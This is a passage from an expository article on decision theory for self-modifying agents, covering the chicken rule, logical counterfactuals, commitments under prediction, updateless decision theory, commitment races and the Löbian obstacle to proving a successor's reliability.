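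To be safe, the chicken rule must check proofs somewhat more than twice as long as those the agent accepts when it compares its options. Suppose the agent accepts proofs of up to a million lines. If it found one proof that the \$10 bill yields \$10 and another that it yields \$0, it could combine them into a proof of slightly more than two million lines that it won't take the \$10. A chicken rule that checked only proofs of up to a million lines could miss the combined proof.

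The agent can still fail if the ordinary proof has more than a million lines, because it may find a spurious proof and nothing that contradicts it. Slepnev calls the limit a "magic constant" because one can't tell from the world's code what it should be. No general method can calculate a sufficient limit for every world, because such a method could also determine whether any program halts. A general test for clashes between rules is impossible for a similar reason.

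*Embedded Agency* argues that uncertainty often doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. A direct counterpart of the chicken rule would be to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

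The agent could also act at random now and then, a method called *epsilon-exploration*. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what each action does. This works better for a lender choosing among ordinary loans than for one adopting a rule it may never reconsider.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from random actions when somebody predicts its choices. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem usually takes one box but takes both at random one time in a hundred. If the predictor's copy of the agent makes its random choices independently, the predictor will usually have predicted one box when the agent takes both. The agent will then get \$1,001,000 and learn that taking both boxes pays better. In the discussion under his 2011 post, Slepnev objects that randomness works as intended only if all copies of the agent make the same random choices, which he considers unrealistic.

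### Supposing that a program had answered differently

A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a mathematical fact, such as the output of a particular program, were different. The chicken rule helps an agent avoid some bad logical counterfactuals about itself, but it doesn't define good ones or help with counterfactuals about other programs.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always chooses Low. The options High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. An analyst who wants to know which option would have been best for the program starts by looking for a proof that some option gives the highest payoff. Because the program never chooses Med, the analyst can prove that if it chooses Med, it gets 3, and may therefore recommend Med. The chicken rule doesn't help here, because the analyst can't make the program choose Med. Soares and Fallenstein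 ask whether such a program has options at all, or is like a rock with "Low" written on it.

A lender is in the analyst's position when it asks what would have happened if it had lent on day two to the partner that had defaulted.

A possible answer is to judge a conditional by how it is proved. In a comment on Slepnev's 2011 post, a reader suggests rejecting "if X, then Y" when its shortest proof works by disproving X or by proving Y without using X. Slepnev replies that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer.

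*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges a related conjecture by Scott Garrabrant. In its example, action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so action 1 seems to be worth 10. But PA proves that it yields 0:

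1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 yields 10.
2. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and hence that PA is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency. So PA is inconsistent, and action 1 yields 0.

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this failure, because it would never be triggered. To prove that the agent won't take action 1, PA would have to prove that a certain statement has no proof. That would amount to proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. PA therefore rules out neither action, but the agent still assigns the wrong value to one of them.

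In 2018, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questioned whether the supposition has to be mathematically false. He was discussing functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an agent considers each option by supposing that its decision procedure selects it. This is mathematically impossible for every option but one. Schwarz asked why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses the option, which is an ordinary possibility because other agents could choose the option. Under this approach, the lender would ask how well lenders that adopt D do.

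This works well if the world responds only to what the lender does. Benson-Tilsen similarly says of his own model that, in such a world, the agent could put other possible policies in its place and correctly work out what each would earn. He doesn't use this method, because he wants to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. If a predictor runs a copy of this lender, imagining a different lender doesn't settle whether the copy changes too. Whether taking both boxes looks better than taking one depends on that. Schwarz, who thinks functional decision theory gives "insane recommendations" in several cases involving predictors or copies, may not consider this a serious objection.

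Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, and *Embedded Agency* still listed the problem as open in 2019. In 2025 Demski and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that an agent doesn't know its own policy. The lender can then give both "I adopt C" and "I adopt D" a positive probability and compare their expected values.

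## Commitments made after a prediction

A lender that compares C and D by expected value has to decide how to account for other people's predictions. Suppose a borrower reads the lender's program to predict whom it will lend to. If he reads it next week, the rule the lender adopts today will affect his prediction. If he read it last week, nothing the lender does now can affect his prediction. CDT counts only what an act causes, so it can recommend a commitment before the borrower reads the program and reject the same commitment afterwards.

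### Before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein show the effect in a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. A player's own payoffs are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. But each player gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect.

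In the example, an agent will play against an exact copy of itself:

1. The agent may modify itself.
2. Somebody copies the agent.
3. The original and the copy may each modify themselves.
4. They play the game.

Both run the same deterministic program with the same information, so they always make the same choice.

At step 1, an agent that follows CDT can see that if it stays as it is, both players will defect and it will get 1. If it modifies itself to cooperate, the copying will duplicate the change, both players will cooperate, and it will get 2. The modification causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends it. The agent would give up as much as 1 of its payoff for the chance to modify itself.

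Now suppose it had no such opportunity until step 3. The copy already exists, and the agent's choice has no causal effect on it. If $p$ is the probability that the copy will cooperate, the agent expects

$$2p + 0(1-p) = 2p$$

from cooperating and

$$3p + 1(1-p) = 2p + 1$$

from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is. CDT therefore rejects the modification it recommended at step 1, and the agent would pay up to 1 to avoid it. The copy reaches the same conclusion, so they both defect and get 1.

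Irene abandoned her diet because her preferences changed between morning and dinner. This agent's preferences stay the same throughout, but its choice can affect less at step 3 than at step 1. Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT, this target changes over time even with constant preferences.

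The copy doesn't have to be perfect, because cooperating does better than defecting as long as the opponent matches the agent's choice more than 75% of the time. At 90%, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent's own programmers might be able to predict it with 90% accuracy.

Many decision theorists nevertheless think that defecting against a copy is rational. Soares and Fallenstein agree that if an outsider could reprogram one of the two players after the copying, the outsider should make that player defect, because the change would not affect the other player. The two sides disagree about whether an agent making its own choice is in the outsider's position, since its choice is the output of a program that the copy is also running.

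### The rule that CDT would adopt

Suppose that at time $t$ the agent can choose the rule $r$ that it will follow from then on. If somebody copies the agent after $t$, the copy will follow $r$ too. If somebody copied it before $t$, CDT assigns the copy a fixed probability $p$ of cooperating. With $u$ for the agent's payoff, the value of the rule is

$$u(r, r)$$

against a later copy, and

$$p\,u(r, \text{cooperate}) + (1-p)\,u(r, \text{defect})$$

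against an earlier one. Cooperating maximises the first expression, by 2 to 1. Defecting maximises the second, by $2p+1$ to $2p$. A rule can treat the two opponents differently, so the best rule by CDT's standard cooperates with copies made after $t$ and defects against copies made before $t$.

The same reasoning applies to predictions. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, at time $t$, CDT recommends permanently changing the agent so that it always chooses whatever would have been best according to the causal effects as they stood at $t$. The successor no longer follows CDT, since it cooperates at step 4, when its choice can no longer affect the copy. But it takes account only of dependencies that arise after the change, so it treats an older copy or prediction just as its predecessor would have. Waiting doesn't help, because the successor continues to judge everything, including any further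 changes to itself, from the standpoint of $t$.

This defect may remain important even though old predictions should matter less over time, because anyone who has kept the agent's original code can use it to create a new problem.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can perfectly predict an agent from its code. She has a virus that will cost the agent and herself at least \$150 million each unless the agent pays her \$100 million within a day. She releases the virus only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, because losing \$100 million is better than losing \$150 million. The researcher foresees this, so she releases the virus. She would not have released it against an agent that refuses to pay. If the agent can commit to refusing before she gets its code, CDT recommends committing.

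In the *retro blackmail* version, the blackmailer already has the agent's original code. The agent then gets a chance to modify itself before she decides whether to release the virus, and she predicts from that code whether it will. An agent following CDT reasons that its choice can't affect her prediction. If she predicts that it will refuse to pay, it doesn't need to commit to refusing. If she predicts that it will pay, she will release the virus anyway, and the commitment would turn a loss of \$100 million into one of \$150 million. So it declines to commit, and she collects the money. If it were certain of being blackmailed, it would even pay \$49 million to avoid the commitment, since 49 + 100 is less than 150.

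An agent could also reason that the code the researcher is studying faces the same question and will give the same answer. If the agent commits, the researcher will have predicted this and won't release the virus.

A late commitment can therefore work only if the prediction already takes it into account. A borrower who read the lender's program on Monday and worked out how it would revise itself by Friday has in effect predicted Friday's rule. If he considered only Monday's rule, his prediction doesn't depend on Friday's, and the lender can't influence him by adopting a new one.

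### Acting as one would have committed to act

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes the timing of a commitment irrelevant. In Demski and colleagues' informal summary, the agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered in advance that it might end up in its present situation. It then does that, whether or not it ever made the commitment, whereas McClennen's resolute agent carries out a plan that it actually made.

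The agent finds the policy that looks best from its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for its present observation. In the blackmail case, the best policy is to refuse to pay if the virus appears, so the agent refuses when it sees the virus. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing this way. Taking the best action in light of each observation is itself one of the policies the agent compares. If another policy is better, an agent that reconsiders at each observation can't always follow it.

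However, choosing whole policies does not solve retro blackmail if the agent compares them by their causal effects, because it still treats the prediction from its old code as fixed. Under UDT, the agent therefore also assumes that if its program gave a different answer, every copy would give that answer too. This requires logical counterfactuals, which still lack a satisfactory definition.

In the cases so far, an agent that would have committed ends up better off. *Counterfactual mugging*, which Nesov published in 2009, is harder to accept. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules when the coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the money.

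Paying now gains the agent nothing, so CDT recommends refusing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 45$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. UDT recommends paying.

Unlike an agent that refuses the blackmailer and never meets the virus, an agent that pays here loses \$10, and the gain that justifies the payment belongs to a case that didn't happen. Critics can reasonably ask why the agent should care about that case once it knows how the coin landed. A supporter of UDT can answer that even a self-modifying CDT agent would have committed to paying if it had been offered the chance before the toss. Whether a CDT agent pays on heads therefore depends on whether it had an earlier chance to modify itself.

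### When an updateless agent uses evidence

Despite the name, an updateless agent uses what it learns. Demski and colleagues illustrate this using a version of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. At first, the agent regards every possible bias as equally likely. The predictor tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then makes the toss that counts.

Let $h$ be the probability of heads after the demonstration. Suppose that on tails the predictor works out what the agent would have done on heads *after seeing the same demonstration*. Paying is then worthwhile if

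$$100(1-h) > 10h, \quad \text{that is, if } h < \tfrac{10}{11}.$$

If the agent starts with every bias equally likely and then sees $n$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of another head is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After nine heads this is 10/11, so paying and refusing are equally good. After ten it is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. Under UDT, the agent should use the evidence here as an ordinary gambler would.

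Now suppose the predictor ignores what the demonstration showed. On tails it pays the \$100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over every demonstration the agent might have seen. Being willing to pay after ten heads then also raises the agent's chance of getting \$100 after every other demonstration. At the outset, the coin that counts is equally likely to land heads or tails. If a demonstration has probability $q$, being willing to pay after it adds $q \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 = 50q$ dollars to the value of the policy and costs at most $10q$. So the agent should pay regardless of what the demonstration showed.

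In this example, an updateless agent uses a piece of evidence if and only if the predictor does. More generally, it acts like an ordinary agent if its choice in one situation has little effect on the probability of other situations or on its payoffs in them. A lender would therefore use repayment histories in the usual way if its borrowers couldn't predict its decisions.

### Seeing what one's own policy rules out

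In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the boxes are transparent. The small box always contains \$1,000. The predictor puts \$1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money there, would leave the small box behind. If the agent sees that the large box is full, should it take both boxes?

CDT and *evidential decision theory* (EDT) both recommend taking both boxes. EDT ranks each act by the value the agent expects given that it performs the act. The agent can see the million, so leaving the small box costs it \$1,000. UDT recommends leaving the small box, because an agent with that policy finds the large box full.

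An agent that would take both boxes never sees a full large box in this problem. If it knew its policy and knew that the predictor was infallible, seeing the full box would contradict its beliefs, and in classical logic it could then prove anything. Its policy must still include an action for that observation, because the predictor's decision depends on that action.

There is also a version in which the predictor considers what the agent would do if the large box were *empty*, and fills it only if the agent would leave the small box even then. An agent's plan for both observations determines what it earns:

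| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Earnings when the predictor considers a full box | Earnings when the predictor considers an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave small box | Leave small box | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| Leave small box | Take small box | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 |
| Take both | Leave small box | \$0 | \$1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take small box | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

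In the last column, the best policy is to leave the \$1,000 behind if the agent sees that the large box is empty. An agent with this policy never has to do this, because the large box is always full.

To make sense of such instructions, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an updateless agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really making the observation or is part of somebody's prediction of what it would do.

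### Which problems an agent can face

Demski's essay *Coherent care* (2026) examines the temptation to dismiss a problem because it describes something an agent could never see. It compares transparent Newcomb with the *smoking lesion* problem, in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. An agent that enjoys smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

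CDT recommends smoking, so an agent that knows it follows CDT knows it will smoke whether or not it has the lesion. It can't consistently believe that smoking is evidence of the lesion in its own case, so it doesn't fit the problem as stated. An agent that takes both boxes doesn't seem to fit transparent Newcomb either. Demski nevertheless regards transparent Newcomb as well defined and the smoking lesion as defective.

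To explain the difference, *Coherent care* defines a decision problem as a function that takes an agent's way of deciding as its input and produces a world, perhaps partly at random. The function can depend on what the agent would do in various situations, but not on the agent's code. Transparent Newcomb works with any agent. The function checks what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, leaves the box empty if the agent would take both boxes and fills it otherwise, and then lets the agent choose.

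A problem is *calibrated* for an agent if the beliefs it gives the agent match what actually happens when that agent is in it. *Coherent care* offers two definitions:

- Under *observation calibration*, the agent's probabilities after an observation must match the true probabilities given that observation. The requirement lapses for observations that never occur. Transparent Newcomb therefore passes even for an agent that takes both boxes. The smoking lesion fails for an agent that follows CDT, because the link between smoking and the lesion doesn't exist among such agents.
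- Under *subjective-state calibration*, the agent's beliefs must be accurate whenever it is asked to choose, even if a predictor is only imagining the choice. The simple version of transparent Newcomb fails, because the predictor may imagine an agent that believes the box is full when it is not.

One can repair the simple version by telling the agent only that the box *appears* to be full. The agent must then allow that it may be in the predictor's imagination. If it gives this a 1% chance and cares about what the real agent gets, leaving the small box is worth about 0.01 × \$1,000,000 = \$10,000 and costs at most \$1,000. Even an agent that acts on all its evidence could therefore leave the small box.

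The choice of definition therefore matters to the debate about UDT. UDT is optimal if observation calibration is enough and we judge agents by their average earnings. If a problem must satisfy the other definition, agents that use all their evidence have what they need to choose well. *Coherent care* tentatively favours observation calibration as the more general idea, but leaves open whether the two are equally expressive.

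David Lewis, a defender of CDT, rejected a requirement of this kind. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge might never face some of these problems, but thought decision theory should also advise agents that are only partly rational. Demski answers that an agent's designer has no reason to build in such a flaw, and that an agent can learn how it behaves even if it can't inspect its own reasoning. He concedes that calibration is an idealisation, since real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances.

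Others deny there is a conflict to settle. The philosopher Will MacAskill holds that, under CDT, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski objects that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't make some of its decisions work against others. This objection is stronger for a self-modifying agent than for most people, because a person may be unable to become the sort who cooperates, but the agent can install that policy and then has to decide whether to keep it.

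### When the prior is poor

UDT depends on a prior, which a decision problem doesn't supply. EDT needs only the agent's present beliefs, and CDT needs those plus causal information. *Coherent care* counts UDT's dependence on a prior as a drawback.

This drawback is especially serious for an agent with limited computing power. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible" because it forms its earliest beliefs before it has had time to think, so they can be almost arbitrary. If the agent later acts as it would have committed to act at the start, it defers to those beliefs.

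Suppose the lender's prior gives a 1% chance to living in a kingdom whose ruler pays \$10,000 to anyone who would refuse a counterfactual mugger elsewhere, and a 99% chance to living in an ordinary place where the mugger operates. A policy of paying the mugger is worth 0.99 × \$45 = \$44.55, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × \$10,000 = \$100, so the updateless lender refuses. It keeps refusing after learning for certain that it doesn't live in the kingdom, whereas a lender that updated its beliefs would stop considering the ruler's reward. A prior broad enough to learn from will contain many possibilities like this, and they may not cancel out.

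A good prior can also lead to odd behaviour. The mugger might return every week, always referring to the same coin toss, and rightly say that he would have paid \$100 a week if the coin had landed tails. The calculation is the same every week, so an updateless lender that can afford the payments never stops paying. Someone who finds this absurd could require the lender, after some delay, to act on everything it has learned. But by the lender's prior, this rule would cost it money, so a lender that could modify itself would have a reason to remove the rule at the start.

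### Races to commit

A commitment made in advance can also be a threat to other agents. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether somebody created their present options maliciously. Such an agent gives in to a threat if giving in now has better expected consequences than resisting. Others can benefit by committing first, so everyone has a reason to commit early. For example, in the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

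The agents also have reasons to think longer before they bind themselves. Kokotajlo worries that the race will make them commit much sooner than they otherwise should, when they understand less.

Suppose two drivers each lose 10 in a crash, lose 1 by giving way, and lose nothing if only the other gives way. Each is 95% sure that the other will yield to a firm commitment. Each expects to lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by committing and 1 by giving way, so both commit, and both lose 10. Committing looked best given each driver's prior, so being updateless would not have protected them.

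To prevent its opponent from exploiting what it learns, a driver has to decide which information may affect its choice before it learns anything about the opponent, when it knows least about which information is worth having. If it learned all about the opponent first and then decided what to ignore, that decision would itself depend on what it had learned, and an opponent who could predict the decision could exploit it.

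The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating others until it had committed. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author then claimed only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating to disaster.

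### Keeping an open mind

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a remedy for agents that commit before they have thought of everything. A *closed-minded* agent sticks to its original plan when it becomes aware of a new possibility. An *open-minded* agent revises its prior and switches to the best policy under the revised prior. In the more precise version, it chooses only among policies that fit its record.

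The proposal's main example is a game of Chicken between a driver, Alice, and a predictor that moves first. Alice sees its move before she makes her own, and her payoffs are those of the two drivers above. A normal predictor works out Alice's policy and chooses the best reply. If her policy is to dare whatever she sees, the predictor swerves and she loses nothing. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, it dares and she loses 1.

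There may also be "crazy" predictors who always dare. If $c$ is the prior probability of meeting one, Alice loses $10c$ on average with a policy of always daring and 1 with a policy of swerving when the predictor dares. She should therefore swerve if $c$ is greater than 1/10.

Alice plans to dare before she has thought of crazy predictors. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An open-minded Alice might decide that she should have given the two types of predictor equal probability from the start. She would then lose 5 on average by daring, so she swerves.

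If a normal predictor foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can exploit this by daring, which makes her think of them. She then loses 1 to a predictor that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. The proposal considers a stricter agent that refuses to revise its plan whenever doing so would leave it open to such manipulation. That agent never loses to a normal predictor, but it crashes into every crazy one. No agent can always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also be immune to manipulation. *Open-minded updatelessness* favours the best policy, even though this sometimes lets others exploit the agent.

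In the discussion of the proposal, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up no *expected* value, judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. This is consistent, but the normal predictor responds to what Alice will do, not to which prior she considers correct. An agent that wants others to believe its threats still loses something by being willing to reconsider.

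The proposal also assumes that the agent knows how to construct the revised prior. Under one popular rule, the agent keeps the relative probabilities of the possibilities it had already considered. If the lender thought repayment twice as likely as default, it would keep that ratio after thinking of a third outcome. *Belief revision for growing awareness* argues that rationality does not generally require this. The lender might realise for the first time that borrowers can forge their references, which makes default more likely relative to repayment. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get, and Alice's choice depends on whether that probability is above or below 1/10.

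An agent whose original prior was bad for other reasons gets less help. The lender with the imaginary kingdom had already thought of every relevant possibility but gave one of them too much weight. It would have to revise its principles for setting priors. *Open-minded updatelessness* does not settle how an agent should handle new insights about those principles, how it should treat uncertainty about logic, or whether it should be open-minded about its values.

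A self-modifying agent has to decide whether its successors should stay open-minded too. *Open-minded updatelessness* suggests that such an agent would want to make itself closed-minded only if reconsidering took too much computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or if others would treat a closed-minded agent differently. For example, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. This last condition is likely to hold in a race to commit.

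## Trusting a successor by proof

A lender needs a reason to trust its successors before it leaves them free to reconsider its commitments. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that accept only a proof as that reason. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, describes agents whose whole design tiles, including the goal. Each agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal.

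Suppose the lender wants to keep its business solvent, and call an act *safe* if the business stays solvent after it. The lender reasons in a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA) with some axioms about borrowers, and makes a loan only after proving that the loan is safe. It wants to hand the business to a successor that follows the same standard but finds proofs much faster.

### Trust without prediction

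The lender can't base its trust on predicting every loan the successor will make. If it could work out all the successor's decisions, it could make them itself and wouldn't need the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted the *Vingean principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which says that an agent should be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The lender may read the successor's code to confirm that the vault opens only after a valid proof of safety, but it is not allowed to simulate the successor to find out whether it will lend to Ada on Friday. In the formalism, the lender proves statements about all the successor's available acts without identifying the one it will choose.

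*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, treats this as necessary for any agent with limited computing power. Backward induction, which led Irene to have her jaw wired, violates this condition because the agent must settle what it will do at every later point before making its first choice.

*Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, a 2015 report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, is about how an agent reasons about its later versions. According to MIRI's announcement, they were concerned with agents that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. Much then depends on the first agent's reasoning.

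### The step the lender needs

By reading the successor's code, the lender can prove that it acts only on proofs of safety. With □ again short for "provable in T", this means that for every act $b$,

$$\text{Does}(b) \rightarrow \Box\,\text{Safe}(b).$$

The lender wants to conclude that the successor does only safe things:

$$\text{Does}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b).$$

To get from the first statement to the second, it needs

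$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b),$$

or in words, whatever the successor proves to be safe is safe. This looks harmless, since the successor uses the lender's own theory and the lender relies on that theory whenever it makes a loan. But suppose T proves the statement for every act, and let $b$ be the act of giving the whole vault to the next stranger.

1. T proves "if T proves that giving the vault away is safe, then it is safe".
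2. By Löb's theorem, T proves that giving the vault away is safe.
3. From ordinary facts about money, T also proves that it is not safe.
4. So T is inconsistent.

Therefore, if a lender's theory is consistent and the lender can recognise at least one unsafe act, it can't prove the step it needs. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The lender can't prove that its own theory is reliable, so it can't prove this about anyone else who uses the same theory, even if the successor is perfectly reliable and the lender has found no fault in it.

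The proof of Löb's theorem uses only three features of provability:

- If T proves X, then T also proves □X, because it can check the proof.
- T proves that if "X implies Y" and X are both provable, so is Y.
- T proves that if X is provable, then □X is provable too.

A theory T with enough arithmetic has a sentence L for which it proves that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose T proves □P → P.

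1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P", since the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then □L is provable too, by the third feature.
3. P follows from those two statements, so if L is provable, P is provable.
4. By the supposition, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to L, and T can follow every step so far. So T proves L.
6. By the first feature, T proves that L is provable, and by step 4 it proves P.

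The argument also works if □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" instead of "provable", as long as the three features hold and the agent can form a sentence like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for this reason. In S4 and S5, whatever an agent knows is true, which supplies □P → P for every P. In KD45, a logic of belief, an agent may believe falsehoods but not contradictions, and this restriction is enough to derive a contradiction, as in Gödel's second theorem. According to the paper, most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

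Loosening the lender's standard doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it calls an act *acceptable* if the act is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. The successor's proof that an act is acceptable would then be enough to make it acceptable. But "if T proves that $b$ is acceptable, then $b$ is acceptable" is now true by definition for every act, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every act is acceptable, including giving the vault away.

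An agent could still use its successor as an assistant. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers forbidding the successor to act, so that it only finds proofs for the first agent. The first agent would check each proof itself, so it would not need to accept in general that whatever the successor proves is true. For a program that modifies itself, Weaver suggests that the equivalent might be a limit on which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the successor is to act on its own, the first agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make, which Weaver considers much harder.

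### Successors with weaker theories

PA can't prove that all its theorems are true, but a stronger theory can. Let PA+1 be PA with an added axiom, for every statement, that the statement is true if PA proves it. PA+2 adds the same axioms about PA+1, and so on. A lender that reasons in PA+3 can prove that whatever a successor proves in PA+2 is true, so it can approve that successor. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because □ now means provability in a weaker theory than the lender's own.

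But the lender uses up one level each time it replaces itself. If it starts with PA+3, it can have three successors, which reason in PA+2, PA+1 and PA. The last can still make loans but can't approve another successor in this way. To replace itself once a week for ten years, the lender would have to start with about PA+520.

Starting with an infinite stack doesn't help. Suppose the lender's theory contains the axioms of every PA+n. The lender can then approve a successor that reasons in any one of them, but it has to pick a particular one. If it picks PA+1,000,000, at most a million further successors can follow. Logicians have defined still stronger theories, indexed by *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers beyond infinity. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the line of successors ends however strong the first theory is.

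Later agents can also prove fewer theorems. In the *hydra game*, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which may grow many new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever cuts they make. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, such as 5, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 can prove it for all heights, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height, and it includes the axiom that whatever PA proves is true. So when an agent that reasons in PA+1 builds a successor that reasons in PA, the successor can't prove everything its predecessor could.

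### Sequences of theories that never end

To avoid running out, the lender needs an infinite sequence of theories $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$, each of which proves that the next is *sound*, meaning that everything the next theory proves is true. The lender reasons in $T_0$, its first successor in $T_1$, and so on.

The obvious way to build the sequence, which is to give each $T_n$ the axioms of PA and, for every statement P, the axiom "if $T_{n+1}$ proves P, then P", makes $T_0$ inconsistent. The theories differ only in their indices, so $T_0$ can prove that raising every index by one turns a proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$. $T_0$ therefore proves that if 0 = 1 were provable in $T_0$, it would also be provable in $T_1$, and so true by the axiom about $T_1$. Since $T_0$ also proves that 0 = 1 is false, it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

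Herreshoff's repair, known as *Marcello's waterfall*, attaches a condition to each axiom:

> If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then: if $T_{n+1}$ proves P, then P.

ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than PA. For any particular n, a program can check whether n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, no number does, so each $T_n$ can prove that n does not encode one and then prove that $T_{n+1}$ is sound. But to raise the indices in every possible proof, $T_0$ would have to prove this condition for all n at once. That would amount to proving ZF consistent, and $T_0$ is too weak to do so.

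To show that the repaired sequence is consistent, one can trace a supposed contradiction through its theories. If $T_0$ proved something false, one of its axioms about $T_1$ would have to be false, because its other axioms are true. That axiom is false only if its condition holds and $T_1$ also proves something false. The same argument applies to $T_1$ and $T_2$, and so on, so the condition would have to hold for every n. A contradiction in $T_0$ would therefore lead to a proof that ZF is consistent, in a theory only slightly stronger than PA. No such proof exists if ZF is consistent.

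The lender can now have any number of successors, none of them limited to a theory weaker than PA, but it has to accept the very odd belief that ZF is inconsistent. $T_0$ proves that if the condition held for every n, $T_0$ would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. $T_0$ is consistent, but it is unsound because it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not encode the contradiction.

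Logicians say that $T_0$ has only *nonstandard models*, meaning that its axioms can all be true only of a structure that contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. One of these extra numbers encodes the supposed contradiction in ZF.

A cleverer condition wouldn't have avoided this. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next theory sound, then all the theories in the sequence have only nonstandard models.

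The lender can keep its theories sound if it requires each theory to prove only that the next is free of contradictions, not that the next theory's theorems are true. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs an infinite sequence of such theories.

For some goals, it is enough that $T_1$ is consistent. Suppose $T_1$ proves that the vault never becomes empty, in a world simple enough for $T_1$ to calculate what happens on any given day. If the vault did become empty on day 400, $T_1$ could prove that too and would contradict itself. So if $T_1$ is consistent, the vault never becomes empty. This argument doesn't work for "the borrower repays one day". If he never repays, the events of any single day don't disprove the statement, so a consistent theory may prove it even though it is false.

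### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction lets the successor keep the lender's theory. They add a symbol κ for a whole number, without fixing which number it is. For every statement P(κ), the theory has the axiom

$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \big(\Box P(\kappa) \rightarrow P(\kappa - 1)\big).$$

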